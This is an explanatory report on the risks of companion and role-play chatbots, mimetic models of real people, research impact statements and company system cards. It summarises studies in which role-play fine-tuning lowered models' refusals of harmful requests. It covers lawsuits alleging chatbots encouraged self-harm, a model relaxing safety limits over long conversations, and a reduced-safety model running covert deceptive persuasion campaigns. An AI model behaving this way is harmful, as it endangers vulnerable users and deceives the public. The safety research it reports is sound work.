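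Character.AI also went bankrupt in October 2026. In *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that the company had already been facing serious revenue trouble as well as the lawsuits. A settlement resolves a claim without deciding whether it was true, so we cannot tell from these cases how much the chatbot contributed to any death.

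In another ongoing case, Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour, but the conversations in the complaint date from 2025 and the company has since added safety measures. On 14 October 2026, eight more states announced lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are better read as one set of allegations than as eight independent ones.

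Some experts consulted by Fortune (2026) blame the bonds users form on design features such as a human-like manner, long conversations and memory of personal information. The British trial provides more evidence for the effect of manner than for that of memory. But it tested adults for a few minutes a day, and a lonely teenager who talks to one character for hours may respond differently.

### Laws on companion chatbots

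New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, including referral to crisis services.

New York requires operators to notify users that the companion is not human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California requires a notice whenever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. For users known to be minors, the operator must also take measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

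The rules on suicide address the most serious danger, but the evidence on dependence gives less support to the notices. People in the British trial became more attached in sessions of five to ten minutes, so a three-hour reminder would never have appeared. They also already knew they were talking to an AI. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, believing that a reply came from an AI did not reduce its influence on how people judged their quarrel.

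The definitions also affect which assistants are covered. New York's covers systems that simulate a sustained relationship, and one feature it lists is retaining information about the user to personalise the interaction. California's depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. An assistant that combines preference models without storing conversations might fall outside New York's definition, even if its weight on warmth is close to the level at which attachment peaked. A regulator concerned about dependence would do better to ask companies how relationship-seeking their assistants are and require them to measure what happens to users over months.

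## What harms come from role-play and simulated people?

Role-play systems, such as the chatbots in the Character.AI lawsuits, can do harm in ways other than by encouraging attachment. A character may answer dangerous questions that an ordinary assistant would refuse. If the character imitates a real person, that person may lose work or reputation as a result. Relatives, doctors or courts may also act on what the imitation says as if the person had said it.

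### The person talking to the character

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to play one character each. Before this training, the model refused 98.46% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard safety test. Afterwards, the copies refused 74.78% on average. In one example, the model used the playful tone of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, to justify a harmful action.

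Refusal rates varied widely around the average. The model of Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and the model of Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. Stephen Hawking's refused 88.9% and Queen Catherine's 94%. Even these two were less safe than the original model, which fits earlier findings that further training on harmless text can weaken a model's safety. The character seems to account for much of the rest of the decline. Among the training lines that Zhao and colleagues' software marked as risky, Gaston's were harsher and more exaggerated than his other lines, while Hawking's were less in character. Learning to play the character well therefore helps to keep the Hawking model safe but makes the Gaston model less safe.

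Their remedy uses density ratios to identify risky training lines. The software measures how much more likely the model is to produce a line when its instructions describe the character, and how much more likely when they also encourage unsafe behaviour. A line counts as risky if the unsafe instructions raise its probability more. The method marked 41% of Gaston's lines and 20% of Hawking's as risky. During training, a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on those lines. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests refused, averaged over ten characters.

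| Base model | Before role-play training | After ordinary role-play training | After safety-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 98.5% | 76.4% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 88.2% | 98.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.4% | 93.1% | 96.1% |

Safety-aware training recovered about three-quarters of the lost refusals for Llama, nine-tenths for Qwen and half for Gemma, and the models played their characters about as well as before. ROSE, a method that steers an already trained model towards safety during decoding, brought Llama's refusals back to 97.7% but kept less than half of the improvement in role-play.

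None of these models has more than 9 billion parameters, so the losses may differ in larger ones. Counting refusals may also exaggerate the danger, because an answer in which Gaston boasts but gives no usable instructions does not count as a refusal. On the other hand, the Llama models did worse against requests disguised to get round safety training. They resisted 79% of these before role-play training, 46% after ordinary role-play training and 62% after the safety-aware kind.

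Chen and colleagues tuned the same Llama model on role-play data, so their preference models may also have become less safe. The decline was perhaps smaller, because DPO limits drift from the base model.

### Villains and flawed people

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, tested the effect of villains more directly. They labelled 21 of the same 95 characters as villains and trained Llama-3-8B on mixtures in which villains' dialogue made up from none to half of the data. As the share grew, the model's scores for avoiding offensive and biased content fell steadily, while its scores rose for knowing the role, matching the role's style and reacting to others as a villain would.

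Part of this trade-off comes from how it was measured, because one of the role-play scores counts villainous behaviour as success. The safety test also used multiple-choice questions, which are a better measure of whether a model recognises unsafe content than of what it would say in character.

Tang and colleagues found that models playing villains give unsafe answers mainly when the user's question fits the character's story, a pattern they call "risk coupling". For example, if a user asks the Joker about his bombs, detailed instructions would advance the plot. This resembles the intent legitimation that Guo and colleagues measured, except that the excuse for answering comes from a fact about the character instead of one about the user.

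To reduce the risk, Tang and colleagues trained a model to set itself targets for safety and role-play before each answer, and to favour safety when the question fits the villain. With Llama, the average safety score rose from 0.55 to 0.65 and the role-play score from 0.59 to 0.63. With a Mistral model, the safest version raised safety from 0.65 to 0.72 but lowered role-play from 0.67 to 0.64. In a conversation they present as a success, their Joker explains that he would "never target innocent lives for fun", which parents might welcome but which would probably make the character less useful to a novelist.

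Simulating ordinary human failings raises the same problem. For *HumanLLM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 244 psychological patterns, including personality traits and biases such as blaming outsiders for one's own failures. They generated 11,359 scenarios in which several patterns interact, then trained models on the characters' thoughts, actions and words. Their ethics statement describes a "safety–fidelity tension": a model that portrays antagonistic or cynical people convincingly may also produce toxic or manipulative text outside the story. Some of the patterns, such as deference to authority, can be used to influence people, and a model that portrays these well may be better at exploiting them.

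Wang and colleagues argue this without measuring how often the harm occurs, but one of their experiments makes the argument more plausible. They asked GPT-5-mini and three human experts to rate how human the characters seemed. The experts gave an average of 85 out of 100, and the model gave 54. One character, who blamed outsiders for a failure as the scenario required, scored 5, with "lack of empathy" among the reasons. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models used as judges fail to separate accurate acting from good behaviour. When they replaced the general question with a checklist of specific behaviours, the correlation between the model's scores and the experts' rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.90.

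The checklist measures acting better, but training characters to score well with the old, biased judge would have made them kinder than the script required, though somewhat less realistic. Wang and colleagues intend their checklists to serve as training rewards in future, and using them that way would remove this accidental protection.

### A test that rewards hiding the machine

A convincing character can also leave people unsure whether they are talking to a machine. In Chen and colleagues' role-play test, the model played a human user chatting with an assistant. The judging models rated each message on three criteria, including human-likeness, for which they were told to take off points for robotic phrasing, repetitive templates or signs of "AI-ness". GPT-4o rated the unmodified Llama model 3.47 out of 5 for human-likeness and the best version of the new method 4.19.

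The score is higher when a model conceals that it is an AI, so a developer who adjusted the weights to raise it would be selecting for concealment. Chen and colleagues left the weights equal in this test, so they did not do this. Their experiment also deceived nobody, and a simulated human who keeps mentioning that it is an AI is a poor simulation. Selecting for a higher score could also weaken safety, since a refusal that begins "As an AI" would lose points for human-likeness and probably for staying in character. A company that has to tell its users they are talking to a machine, as the laws in New York and California can require, would do better to put the notice outside the character's speech, where it would not lower the score.

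### The real person behind the imitation

Stephen Hawking died in 2018 and could not have agreed to become one of the 95 characters. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) offers a framework for such cases. A mimetic model learns from one person's data and acts as that person would in new situations, so it is more flexible than a deepfake, which usually shows the person doing something fixed in advance. The paper distinguishes the target, whom the model imitates; the creator, who builds it; the operator, who deploys it; and the interactor, who talks to it, plays against it or watches it.

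Suppose a software firm (the creator) builds a model of Ana (the target) from her old messages, a nursing agency (the operator) buys it, and a manager (the interactor) uses it to practise negotiating her pay. Ana is worse off even though nobody has lied about what the model is. If the manager has 20 possible approaches and each has an independent 10% chance of working on her, trying one in a real conversation has a 10% chance of success. Trying all 20 on a perfectly accurate model first gives the manager an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. As McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out, learning what persuades someone normally requires revealing something about yourself, and practising on a model removes that risk only for the person practising.

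Replacement is another harm that can happen without deception. A tutoring company might use a model of its most popular tutor on days when the tutor is ill, notice that parents are just as happy, and stop employing the tutor. Earlier automation mostly replaced people who did generic work, but a mimetic model threatens people whose work is valuable because nobody else does it in the same way.

Their most surprising argument is that a better imitation of someone can do more harm to that person's reputation, even if it misrepresents them less often, because people believe it more readily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crude model of a politician makes an offensive remark in 10 of 100 conversations, and 5% of listeners take the remark as typical of the politician. That produces 0.5 false impressions. If a better model makes such a remark in only 2 conversations, but 60% of listeners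 take it as typical, it produces 1.2. Openly fictional portrayals can also create false impressions. Obituaries of Mark Felt, the secret source in the Watergate scandal, credited him with the phrase "Follow the money", which a screenwriter had invented for the character based on him.

*InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) shows how accurate such imitations have become. The researchers collected 23,536 public interviews with 1,000 well-known people, averaging 11.5 hours per person. They gave GPT-4.1 material from a person's earlier interviews and compared the model's answers with what the person said in later ones. Three other models judged the answers in the main comparison, which covered 100 people.

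Given only a celebrity's name, GPT-4.1 contradicted known facts about the person in 7% to 20% of its answers, depending on the judge. With 1,000 of the person's earlier answers in the prompt, the rate fell to between 6% and 12%. On multiple-choice questions about the person's life and views, accuracy rose only from 86% to 89%. Personal data therefore add little to the base model's ability to imitate a celebrity. But a base model has no information about Ana, so almost all the ability to imitate her in particular would come from personalisation.

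Li and colleagues also tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on each person's answers. Compared with the same model given 100 answers in its prompt, the tuned version matched the person's personality slightly better (78% against 75%) but contradicted the facts more often (16.6% against 13.8%). If McIlroy-Young and colleagues are right about reputation, this is a bad combination, because sounding like the person makes the errors more believable.

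The framework also helps explain how Li and colleagues handled their data. The 1,000 people are the targets, the researchers are both creators and operators, and no member of the public interacts with the models. Li and colleagues released their procedure and a synthetic sample, but withheld the transcripts, names, sources and trained models. In their ethics statement, they concede that the people simulated gain nothing directly and may be harmed by inaccurate imitations. They also list impersonation, unauthorised commercial use, surveillance and targeted persuasion among the risks.

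The statement relies on the interviews being public and on an institutional ethics review, and does not mention consent from the people simulated. McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that public data do not settle the question of consent, because a model can draw out patterns that no reader of the same material would notice. Withholding the names protects the targets from outsiders, but also prevents them from finding out they were included and objecting. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their precautions cannot stop others from applying the general method to public recordings.

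Combining models makes consent harder still. Ana might agree to a model of her writing style that answers routine messages for her. Someone who obtained it could combine it during decoding with a preference model tuned for selling, producing a sales model that writes like Ana. Neither original model wrongs her on its own, since she consented to the first and the second imitates nobody, so the risk comes from combining them. In 2022, McIlroy-Young and colleagues anticipated a mild version of this, a market in apps that adjust a mimetic model's output, for instance to make its owner sound more polite.

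### People who treat the simulation as the person

Companies and some academics call personalised models "digital twins". The term comes from engineering, where it means a computer model of a machine, such as a turbine. Sensors keep the model up to date, and engineers can check it against the machine. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, argue that no current language model is a digital twin under any of three interpretations of the term.

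The least demanding reading requires only that the model write what the person might plausibly have written. One test is whether people who know the person's work can tell the model's writing from the person's own. In an experiment that Annoni and colleagues cite, researchers put ten questions to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and collected four answers to each from a model trained on his writings. Experts and readers of a philosophy blog could generally distinguish Dennett's answers from the model's. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because people could do much better than the 20% expected from guessing among five answers and still often be wrong. The model was also a version of GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

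A second reading adds that the model must draw on what the person knows and remembers, and behave consistently at work, at home and among friends. No archive holds most of a person's life, least of all thoughts the person never expressed. A model can also be right for the wrong reason. It might correctly say that the philosopher Derek Parfit enjoyed photography, but infer this only from what similar people enjoy, with no link to the trips to Venice that might explain his interest. On the most demanding reading, the model must also have experiences like the person's, and Annoni and colleagues think language models almost certainly have no experiences.

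The label matters most when someone has to make a decision. Some bioethicists have proposed training a model on a patient's writings to predict which treatment the patient would want if unable to choose. Suppose Ana, a nurse, is unconscious, and her sister must decide whether doctors should put her on a ventilator. A model trained on Ana's messages, most of them about dinner and night shifts, replies in her usual short sentences that she would want it. The reply sounds like Ana, but it may reflect what the base model has learned about nurses in general. Annoni and colleagues fear that relatives would defer to such a system even when they have relevant information that the system lacks, and that developers who aim for a "psychological twin" would focus on mannerisms instead of accuracy.

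*InterviewSim* gives some support to both sides. Questions about motives and values, the closest to medical wishes, produced contradictions in less than 3.5% of answers, compared with roughly 16% to 23% for questions about identity, such as a person's background and roles. But a vague statement about values is hard to contradict. When judges instead rated how closely answers matched what the person had said, the best methods scored between 2.6 and 3.5 out of 5, where 3 means moderate overlap. These results also come from people with hours of recorded interviews, which few patients have.

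Grief bots imitate someone who has died. The company Eternos has advertised that a person's "essence lives on in perpetuity", and HereAfter AI, StoryFile and You, Only Virtual sell related services. Annoni and colleagues worry that mourners will come to depend on the bot instead of accepting the death, and may suffer a "second loss" when the company closes the service or an update changes the voice. They also object to proposals for dead people to testify in court through a model, because lawyers can't cross-examine the dead person, the model's answers are only inferences from that person's data, and nobody is accountable for them.

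Annoni and colleagues make a stronger argument against the label "digital twin" than about its effects. They cite an experiment in which people who read about crime as a "virus" favoured social reform, while those who read about it as a "predator" favoured punishment. They present no such experiment on "digital twin", and they call for research into how different labels affect users. They suggest "role-playing system" as a more honest name, since people know that an actor is not the character. Even a model that fails as a twin may be useful if the sister decides better with its prediction than with only her own guess. A plain report that gave the prediction, the passages behind it and a tested error rate would help her more than an imitation of Ana's voice.

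### The case for simulation and its conditions

Practising with a simulated person can benefit both the user and the person simulated. A job applicant who rehearses with a model of the interviewer may learn to present relevant experience more clearly, which also helps the interviewer. A chess coach could let hundreds of students play against a model of the coach's own style, charging less for those games and reserving real lessons for students who pay more. Because the coach is the person simulated as well as the model's creator and operator, there is little problem of consent. Honesty is still a concern, both towards the students and towards anyone who receives a thank-you message that the supposed sender never wrote.

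Researchers want simulated people so they can test ideas before running expensive studies with real ones. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models based on two-hour interviews reproduced people's attitudes much better than models that had only demographic facts. Simulation is more reliable for averages than for individuals. In *PRISM-X*, simulated users ranked the models in the same order as real people did but seldom had the same favourite as the person they imitated. Role-play is easiest to defend in fiction, because a novelist has little use for a model that can't write murderers and liars.

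Researchers who build these systems set conditions on their use. Zhao and colleagues do not let the public talk to their 95 models. Li and colleagues intend their models only for controlled research on ethically obtained data, and rule out using a model in the real world as the person it represents. Wang and colleagues ask for safety training and monitoring before any use outside research, a constant reminder that the character is an AI, and regular check-ins in companion apps. They advise against using their models where one side has much more power than the other, such as in automated negotiation or political messaging.

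These conditions bind only people who choose to follow them. Wang and colleagues released their data, code and trained models publicly, so anyone can download a model that portrays manipulative people well and leave out the reminder. Li and colleagues, who name several of the same dangers, did not release their models. This caution makes it harder for other researchers to check the results, but it also means that a stranger who wants to imitate one of the 1,000 people would have to rebuild the model.

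## How far can the impact statements in research papers be trusted?

An impact statement is about as trustworthy as the evidence its authors give for it. In papers on personalisation, that evidence ranges from a measurement of possible misuse to nothing. This is partly because the conference that introduced impact statements to machine learning gave authors little guidance and little incentive to be candid.

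### From a required section to a checklist

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, required every paper to include a section on its broader impact. Authors had to discuss ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. Those whose work was theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply.

It was unclear what reviewers could do with these sections. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the organisers told authors no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement, but warned that a paper could be rejected on ethical grounds. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate check by ethics specialists. The promise not to reject papers over their statements made it safer to admit a harm, but it also meant that authors faced no penalty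 for a careless statement.

NeurIPS dropped the required section a year later. According to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), the organisers had concluded that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. NeurIPS introduced a checklist that covered reproducibility and good scientific practice, and included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The answer shows whether a paper discusses harms but not how well, since an author who had written one sentence denying all harm could arguably answer yes.

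### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst and colleagues collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers accepted in 2020. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337 words. They read the 361 statements of 60 words or fewer and judged that 185 of them, 10% of all the statements, amounted to declining to discuss impact. The share was 25% among theory papers and 1% among papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

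Ashurst and colleagues measured the tone of impact statements by counting words. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, while synonyms of "strength" appeared 1.3 times and synonyms of "limitation" 0.6 times. This is a crude measure, because an author who promises to reduce errors uses a negative word to describe a benefit. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that authors had reasons to play down harms and few reasons to think hard about them. This is plausible, but it can't be tested by counting words.

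Nanayakkara and colleagues read fewer statements more closely. They took the papers in random order, sorted passages by theme, and stopped after 300 statements, when new ones added little. They found that some authors were much more specific than others. One team worked through what its method could mean for parole decisions. Others named a field in which people might use their work but did not explain how it would affect that field, or wrote that consequences are hard to discuss because they depend on the application. Some mentioned only benefits. When authors admitted uncertainty, they usually wrote about technical problems, such as a false assumption that would lead to wrong results. They only sometimes suggested remedies.

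Lack of effort may explain part of this. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference, in which the majority had spent less than two hours on the statement. But three-quarters of the theory papers contained at least an attempt at a statement, even though their authors could have opted out, which suggests some genuine interest.

Both studies describe the first year of the requirement, when authors had few examples to follow. They show how long and how specific the statements were, but they appeared in 2021, too early to compare the predicted harms with what happened.

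Length is a poor guide to the quality of an impact statement. Ashurst and colleagues checked whether a statement was a real attempt only if it had 60 words or fewer, and counted all longer ones as real attempts. The statement by Chen and colleagues has 62 words, so it would count as a real attempt without being checked.

### Five statements about similar methods

Researchers working on closely related methods have assessed their risks very differently. Four of the five papers in the table below present methods discussed earlier: the chunk-checking method of Chen and colleagues, Drift, EXACT and the reward model that learns from examples. The fifth, *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026), covers a related technique in which a language model predicts a survey participant's answers from a short description of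 that person.

| Paper | Risk named | Evidence offered | Remedy offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | None beyond those of the parts | The method needs no new data or training | Responsible use in benign applications |
| Kim and colleagues (Drift) | Harmful content, among "several ethical risks" | None | Block harmful attributes and filter finished answers |
| Yu and colleagues (EXACT) | Insecure storage of users' histories, bias, manipulation | None | Consent, less data, secure storage, transparency, an opt-out, fixed safety limits |
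| Hong and colleagues (reward model) | Users can steer the model to prefer harmful behaviour | A test in which the model did so in up to 89% of new comparisons | Restrict harmful examples, monitor misuse, keep safety rules that no preference can override |
| Fröhling and colleagues (survey personas) | Profiling, loss of privacy, labour displacement, environmental harm, malicious use | Reasons why the study does not worsen the first two | Reuse existing data, run models locally, do not replace human participants outright |

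These papers illustrate the range of approaches. They are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common each approach is.

### Claims without tests

A simple way to judge an impact statement is to ask which experiment in the paper would have come out differently if the statement were false. No experiment in Chen and colleagues' paper would have, because their ratings for personality and fluency could have been just as high if the combined models had answered twice as many harmful requests as the models they were made from.

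Hong and colleagues do much better, because they support the risk they name with their own results. Two of their other experiments also bear on misuse, but their discussion of broader impacts mentions neither. In one, they reversed some of the examples of a user's preferences given to the reward model, then tested it on moral dilemmas. The share of its choices that followed the reversed preference stayed close to the share of reversed examples, with an average gap of about 8 percentage points when the model had 64 examples. A user could therefore shift the model's standards slightly by including a few bad examples, and a monitor looking for openly harmful sets of examples might miss them.

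In the other experiment, they mixed examples that favoured answering a request with examples that favoured refusing one. As the share that favoured answering grew, the reward model became better at recognising when to answer and worse at recognising when to refuse. Someone who only wanted fewer needless refusals could therefore make an assistant less safe by accident. The size of the effect depended on the underlying model, and with Qwen3-4B, some mixtures produced a reward model that did well on both tasks.

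Even here the evidence is incomplete. Hong and colleagues measured which of two answers the reward model scored higher, not what an assistant guided by it would write. They also did not test any of their proposed safeguards.

Yu and colleagues name three plausible risks but test none of them, although they already had the data to test at least one. That risk is bias, which they worry could arise if preferences correlate with sensitive traits. PRISM, one of their two datasets, records some of these traits, so they could have checked whether the attributes EXACT assigns to users differ between, say, religious groups.

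One of the remedies in the EXACT paper, collecting as little data as possible, also conflicts with the method's design, because EXACT stores another profile each time the user gives feedback on a new question. The paper's evaluation sent users' past choices to Gemini 3 Flash to judge which answers suited them. The choices came from a public research dataset, so this revealed nothing new about anyone. But a company that did the same with its customers' data could be sending private histories to another company.

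Kim and colleagues propose two safeguards for Drift. The first is to check the weights fitted to a user before decoding begins and block any attribute that could lead to harmful content. This would catch attributes with obviously harmful names, but Drift also allows negative weights. A negative weight on "Principled", a harmless-looking attribute in EXACT, could make answers less principled, so a developer would have to check the sign of each weight as well as its attribute's name.

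The second safeguard is a separate safety model that checks the finished answer. Kim and colleagues give a sound reason for this, citing research which found that steering text token by token cannot always produce the same results as filtering complete texts. But they did not measure how much harmful text Drift produces with or without such a filter.

The Drift paper does report a relevant side effect, but outside its impact statement. Drift raised the average uncertainty about the next token from 0.27 to 0.63 bits, equivalent to choosing among 1.5 equally likely tokens instead of 1.2. The paper warns that this makes unreliable tokens more likely and recommends limiting the choice to the most probable ones. This sort of information belongs in an impact statement because it concerns a specific effect of the method and includes a measurement and a remedy.

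### Judging the study instead of its uses

Fröhling and colleagues argue that their work adds no risk to privacy, and unlike Chen and colleagues, they give reasons that fit the claim. They defend the study well by pointing out that they reused surveys others had conducted and ran every model on their own machines, so no participant's answers reached an outside company.

However, the privacy risk of the method depends on whose data people use it with, and the precautions in the study do not affect what data other people use. Fröhling and colleagues compared ways of choosing the five facts about a person that best help a model predict an answer, across four surveys and six language models. Choosing them by simple correlations in the survey data worked best, and personal descriptions helped most with questions on which people disagree. A political campaign with a file on every voter could use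 the same procedure to guess opinions on divisive issues, although its guesses about individuals might be poor, because the study is mainly concerned with matching the answers of a whole population.

Fröhling and colleagues also argue that their work reduces the risk of stereotyping people, since it looks beyond the usual age, gender and race. That may be true, but a richer description requires more personal information, so it could lower one risk in Kirk and colleagues' taxonomy while raising another. Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the selected attributes for bias, which would have tested their argument directly.

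Chen and colleagues make a similar mistake when they infer that there are no new risks because there is no new data or training. The method in *LATTE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how weak that inference is. It also leaves the language model unchanged, but it compares a user's review of a product with earlier reviews of the same product by similar people to work out what is distinctive about the user. A small additional model then forecasts how the user's taste will change, and the language model writes to suit the forecast.

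If Ana's assistant worked this way, its profile of her would depend partly on strangers' data. It would also act on a forecast of what she will want before she has expressed it. The forecast is a list of 1,024 numbers that she could not read or correct, unlike her weights in Drift. These concerns apply whether or not anyone retrained the language model.

### Treating the parts as fixed

The risks of a combination of models can differ from those of its parts, as the mathematics of products and negative weights shows. Chen and colleagues seem to assume otherwise when they compare their method with "the base and preference models used". The parts can also change. In one experiment, they kept their own preference models but replaced the base model with models that other developers had specialised for personality simulation and role-play. The combinations scored slightly higher than the specialised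 models alone: 3.95 against 3.87 for personality types and 4.32 against 4.26 for role-play.

Chen and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage, and it is one for quality, but it also means that a safety test of one set of parts does not cover the next. With a new base model, the density ratios compare each preference model with a model it was not tuned from, so they reflect the difference between the two base models as well as the user's preference. If the new base model refuses fewer dangerous requests than the old one, this difference could push the combination back towards refusing. Only a test of the combination could show whether that push outweighs the new model's greater willingness to comply.

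Details that seem harmless can also affect a model when added to a prompt. Fröhling and colleagues cite a study in which irrelevant details about a persona, such as a name or favourite colour, lowered a model's performance by up to 30 percentage points. A developer who judged each detail separately would have had no reason to expect this drop.

### How much can authors foresee?

Researchers who publish a general technique cannot foresee everything people will do with it, and long lists of speculative harms do not help readers. Fröhling and colleagues correctly write that labour displacement, environmental harm and malicious use are relevant to all applications of language models, but this gives readers no information about their particular method. The list Yu and colleagues give would fit almost any personalised assistant. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a related concern, that authors who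 do not have to consult the people affected may describe abstract harms instead of likely ones.

The difficulty of foreseeing uses is a good argument against requiring every author to make predictions, but it does not justify denying risk. If Chen and colleagues cannot foresee how people will use their method, they cannot know that it brings no new risks. Their position would be easier to defend if they reported what they tested and said that other risks were unknown. They also foresaw two uses, personalised assistants and creative simulations, and could have considered what might go wrong with those.

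Readers also affect how candid authors are. Hong and colleagues looked for a danger in their reward model and reported it, which is partly why the model looks more dangerous than Chen and colleagues' method. If reviewers hold such results against a paper, authors will learn not to run the tests.

### A good statement for a composition method

A better statement need not be longer or wait for new experiments. Chen and colleagues could have written something like this:

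> The method itself trains no new models. This paper does not test whether combinations answer more harmful requests than their parts do. Negative weights may reverse safety training, so services should not allow them on safety-tuned models. A user's weights are personal data.

That is 43 words, 19 fewer than the original. It separates what is known from what is untested, and a company can act on it.

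To support a claim that combining models adds no risk, authors would need to test the models both separately and together. They would also need to name the base model, the preference models, the range of weights and the decoding algorithm, because a result for one setup may not hold for another.

| Concern | Test of the parts | Test of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Give the base model and each preference model the same harmful requests | Repeat the requests with equal weights, the recommended weights and the worst weights that a search can find |
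| Lost refusals | Measure how much each preference model changes the probability of a refusal | Count how often the software rejects a refusal that the base model has begun |
| Flattery | Measure how often each model sides with a user who is wrong | Learn weights from users' choices over several rounds and measure again |
| Privacy | Check whether any part was tuned on one person's data | Try to predict users' age, religion or health from their weights |
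| Cheap misuse | Estimate the cost of removing a part's safety training by further tuning | Estimate the cost of doing the same with negative weights |

Tests of the whole system should use the algorithm that users would run, including its shortcuts, since a guarantee for an idealised version may not carry over. Authors should compare the system with both its riskiest part and the base model, and report the results, because a company may care about either comparison. Most research teams cannot measure harms that develop over months, so authors need only state that nobody has tested for these and name the outcomes that a company should track.

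The number of requests also matters. Suppose the riskiest part answers 5% of 400 harmful requests and the combination answers 7% of another 400. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.3 to +5.3 percentage points, so the combination could be slightly safer or much more dangerous. Narrowing the margin of error to one percentage point would take about 4,300 requests per system, although fewer may be enough if both systems receive the same ones. Even if a combination refuses all 400 requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.7%.

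Searching for the worst weights can also exaggerate the danger. If an author tried 100 weightings that all had a true rate of 5%, with a fresh set of 400 requests for each, the worst would probably show a rate of about 8% by chance. The author should test the worst weighting again on new requests before reporting it as a danger. An author who wants to recommend the safest-looking weighting should retest it in the same way.

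## How far can companies' own risk assessments be trusted?

Unlike most people who write impact statements, companies can study how millions of people use an assistant, test a change on some of those users and hold back a model that does badly. But they also earn money from releasing models. Their published tests are much more informative about harm in a single answer than about harm that builds up as someone uses a personalised assistant.

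### What system cards test

A system card describes how a company tested a new model. A safety framework sets out which dangers the company watches for and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks concentrate on catastrophes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has more than 60 pages on how models with harmful goals might cause one. The tests most relevant to personalisation are elsewhere in the system cards, under headings such as mental health.

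Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports tests of single messages and of long conversations. In the single-message tests, the model receives one risky request and passes if its answer does not assist harm. In the long-conversation tests, another Claude model plays a user with a persona and tactics written by policy experts, and the tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. The table gives the share of tests passed by the model alone, as outside developers can use it, and by the model with the instructions that Anthropic adds on its own site, claude.ai.

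| Test | Model alone | With claude.ai's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, single messages | 99.3% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, whole conversations | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety, single messages | 99.9% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, whole conversations | 84% | 100% |

An independent 0.7% chance of failure at each turn would not explain the drop from 99.3% to 60%, because the model would still get through ten turns 93% of the time. Either the longer tests apply a much stricter standard or they expose a weakness that single-message tests miss. Anthropic's reviewers saw some evidence of such a weakness, since the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. They also found it somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate. Guo and colleagues found a similar effect with harmless memories.

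The 60% figure has a margin of error of 14 percentage points either way, about what a sample of 50 conversations would give. That margin is too wide to show whether the model improved on its predecessor, which scored 54%.

The difference between the two columns matters for personalised products. A company that builds a companion app on the model does not automatically get claude.ai's instructions, and it may add a persona and stored memories that Anthropic never tested. Anthropic encourages such companies to add comparable safeguards, but a good score on claude.ai is weak evidence of how an app without them would behave.

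The card has no section on memory or emotional attachment. It touches on attachment in a remark about eating disorders, which reports, without giving a figure, that reviewers found the model less likely than its predecessor to promise unconditional availability or present itself as a confidant. Anthropic's earlier post *Protecting well being of users* covers suicide, self-harm and sycophancy.

Anthropic's manipulation tests produced scores but no clear conclusion. Anthropic told a version of the model with reduced safety training to run two covert campaigns on a simulated social network, one to discourage people from voting for a candidate and one to inflame social divisions. It scored 29.5 out of 32 on the first and 28.5 on the second, while Claude Opus 5 scored 23.5 and 26. These scores fall in the second of Anthropic's two tiers of manipulation risk. A model in that tier can run a deceptive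 campaign with less than 10% human oversight, win people's trust and change their beliefs over time without their noticing.

Anthropic nevertheless classified the result as "inconclusive", because the model scored near the test's maximum and the test's targets were simulated by Claude. Both reasons are sound, and *PRISM-X* also found that simulated users were poor stand-ins for individual people. But if a test cannot show that a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold does little to restrain the company. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the next model's biological tests, arguing that Anthropic gathers data and then relies on judgement, without making clear what score would have triggered stricter measures. Mowshowitz still thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

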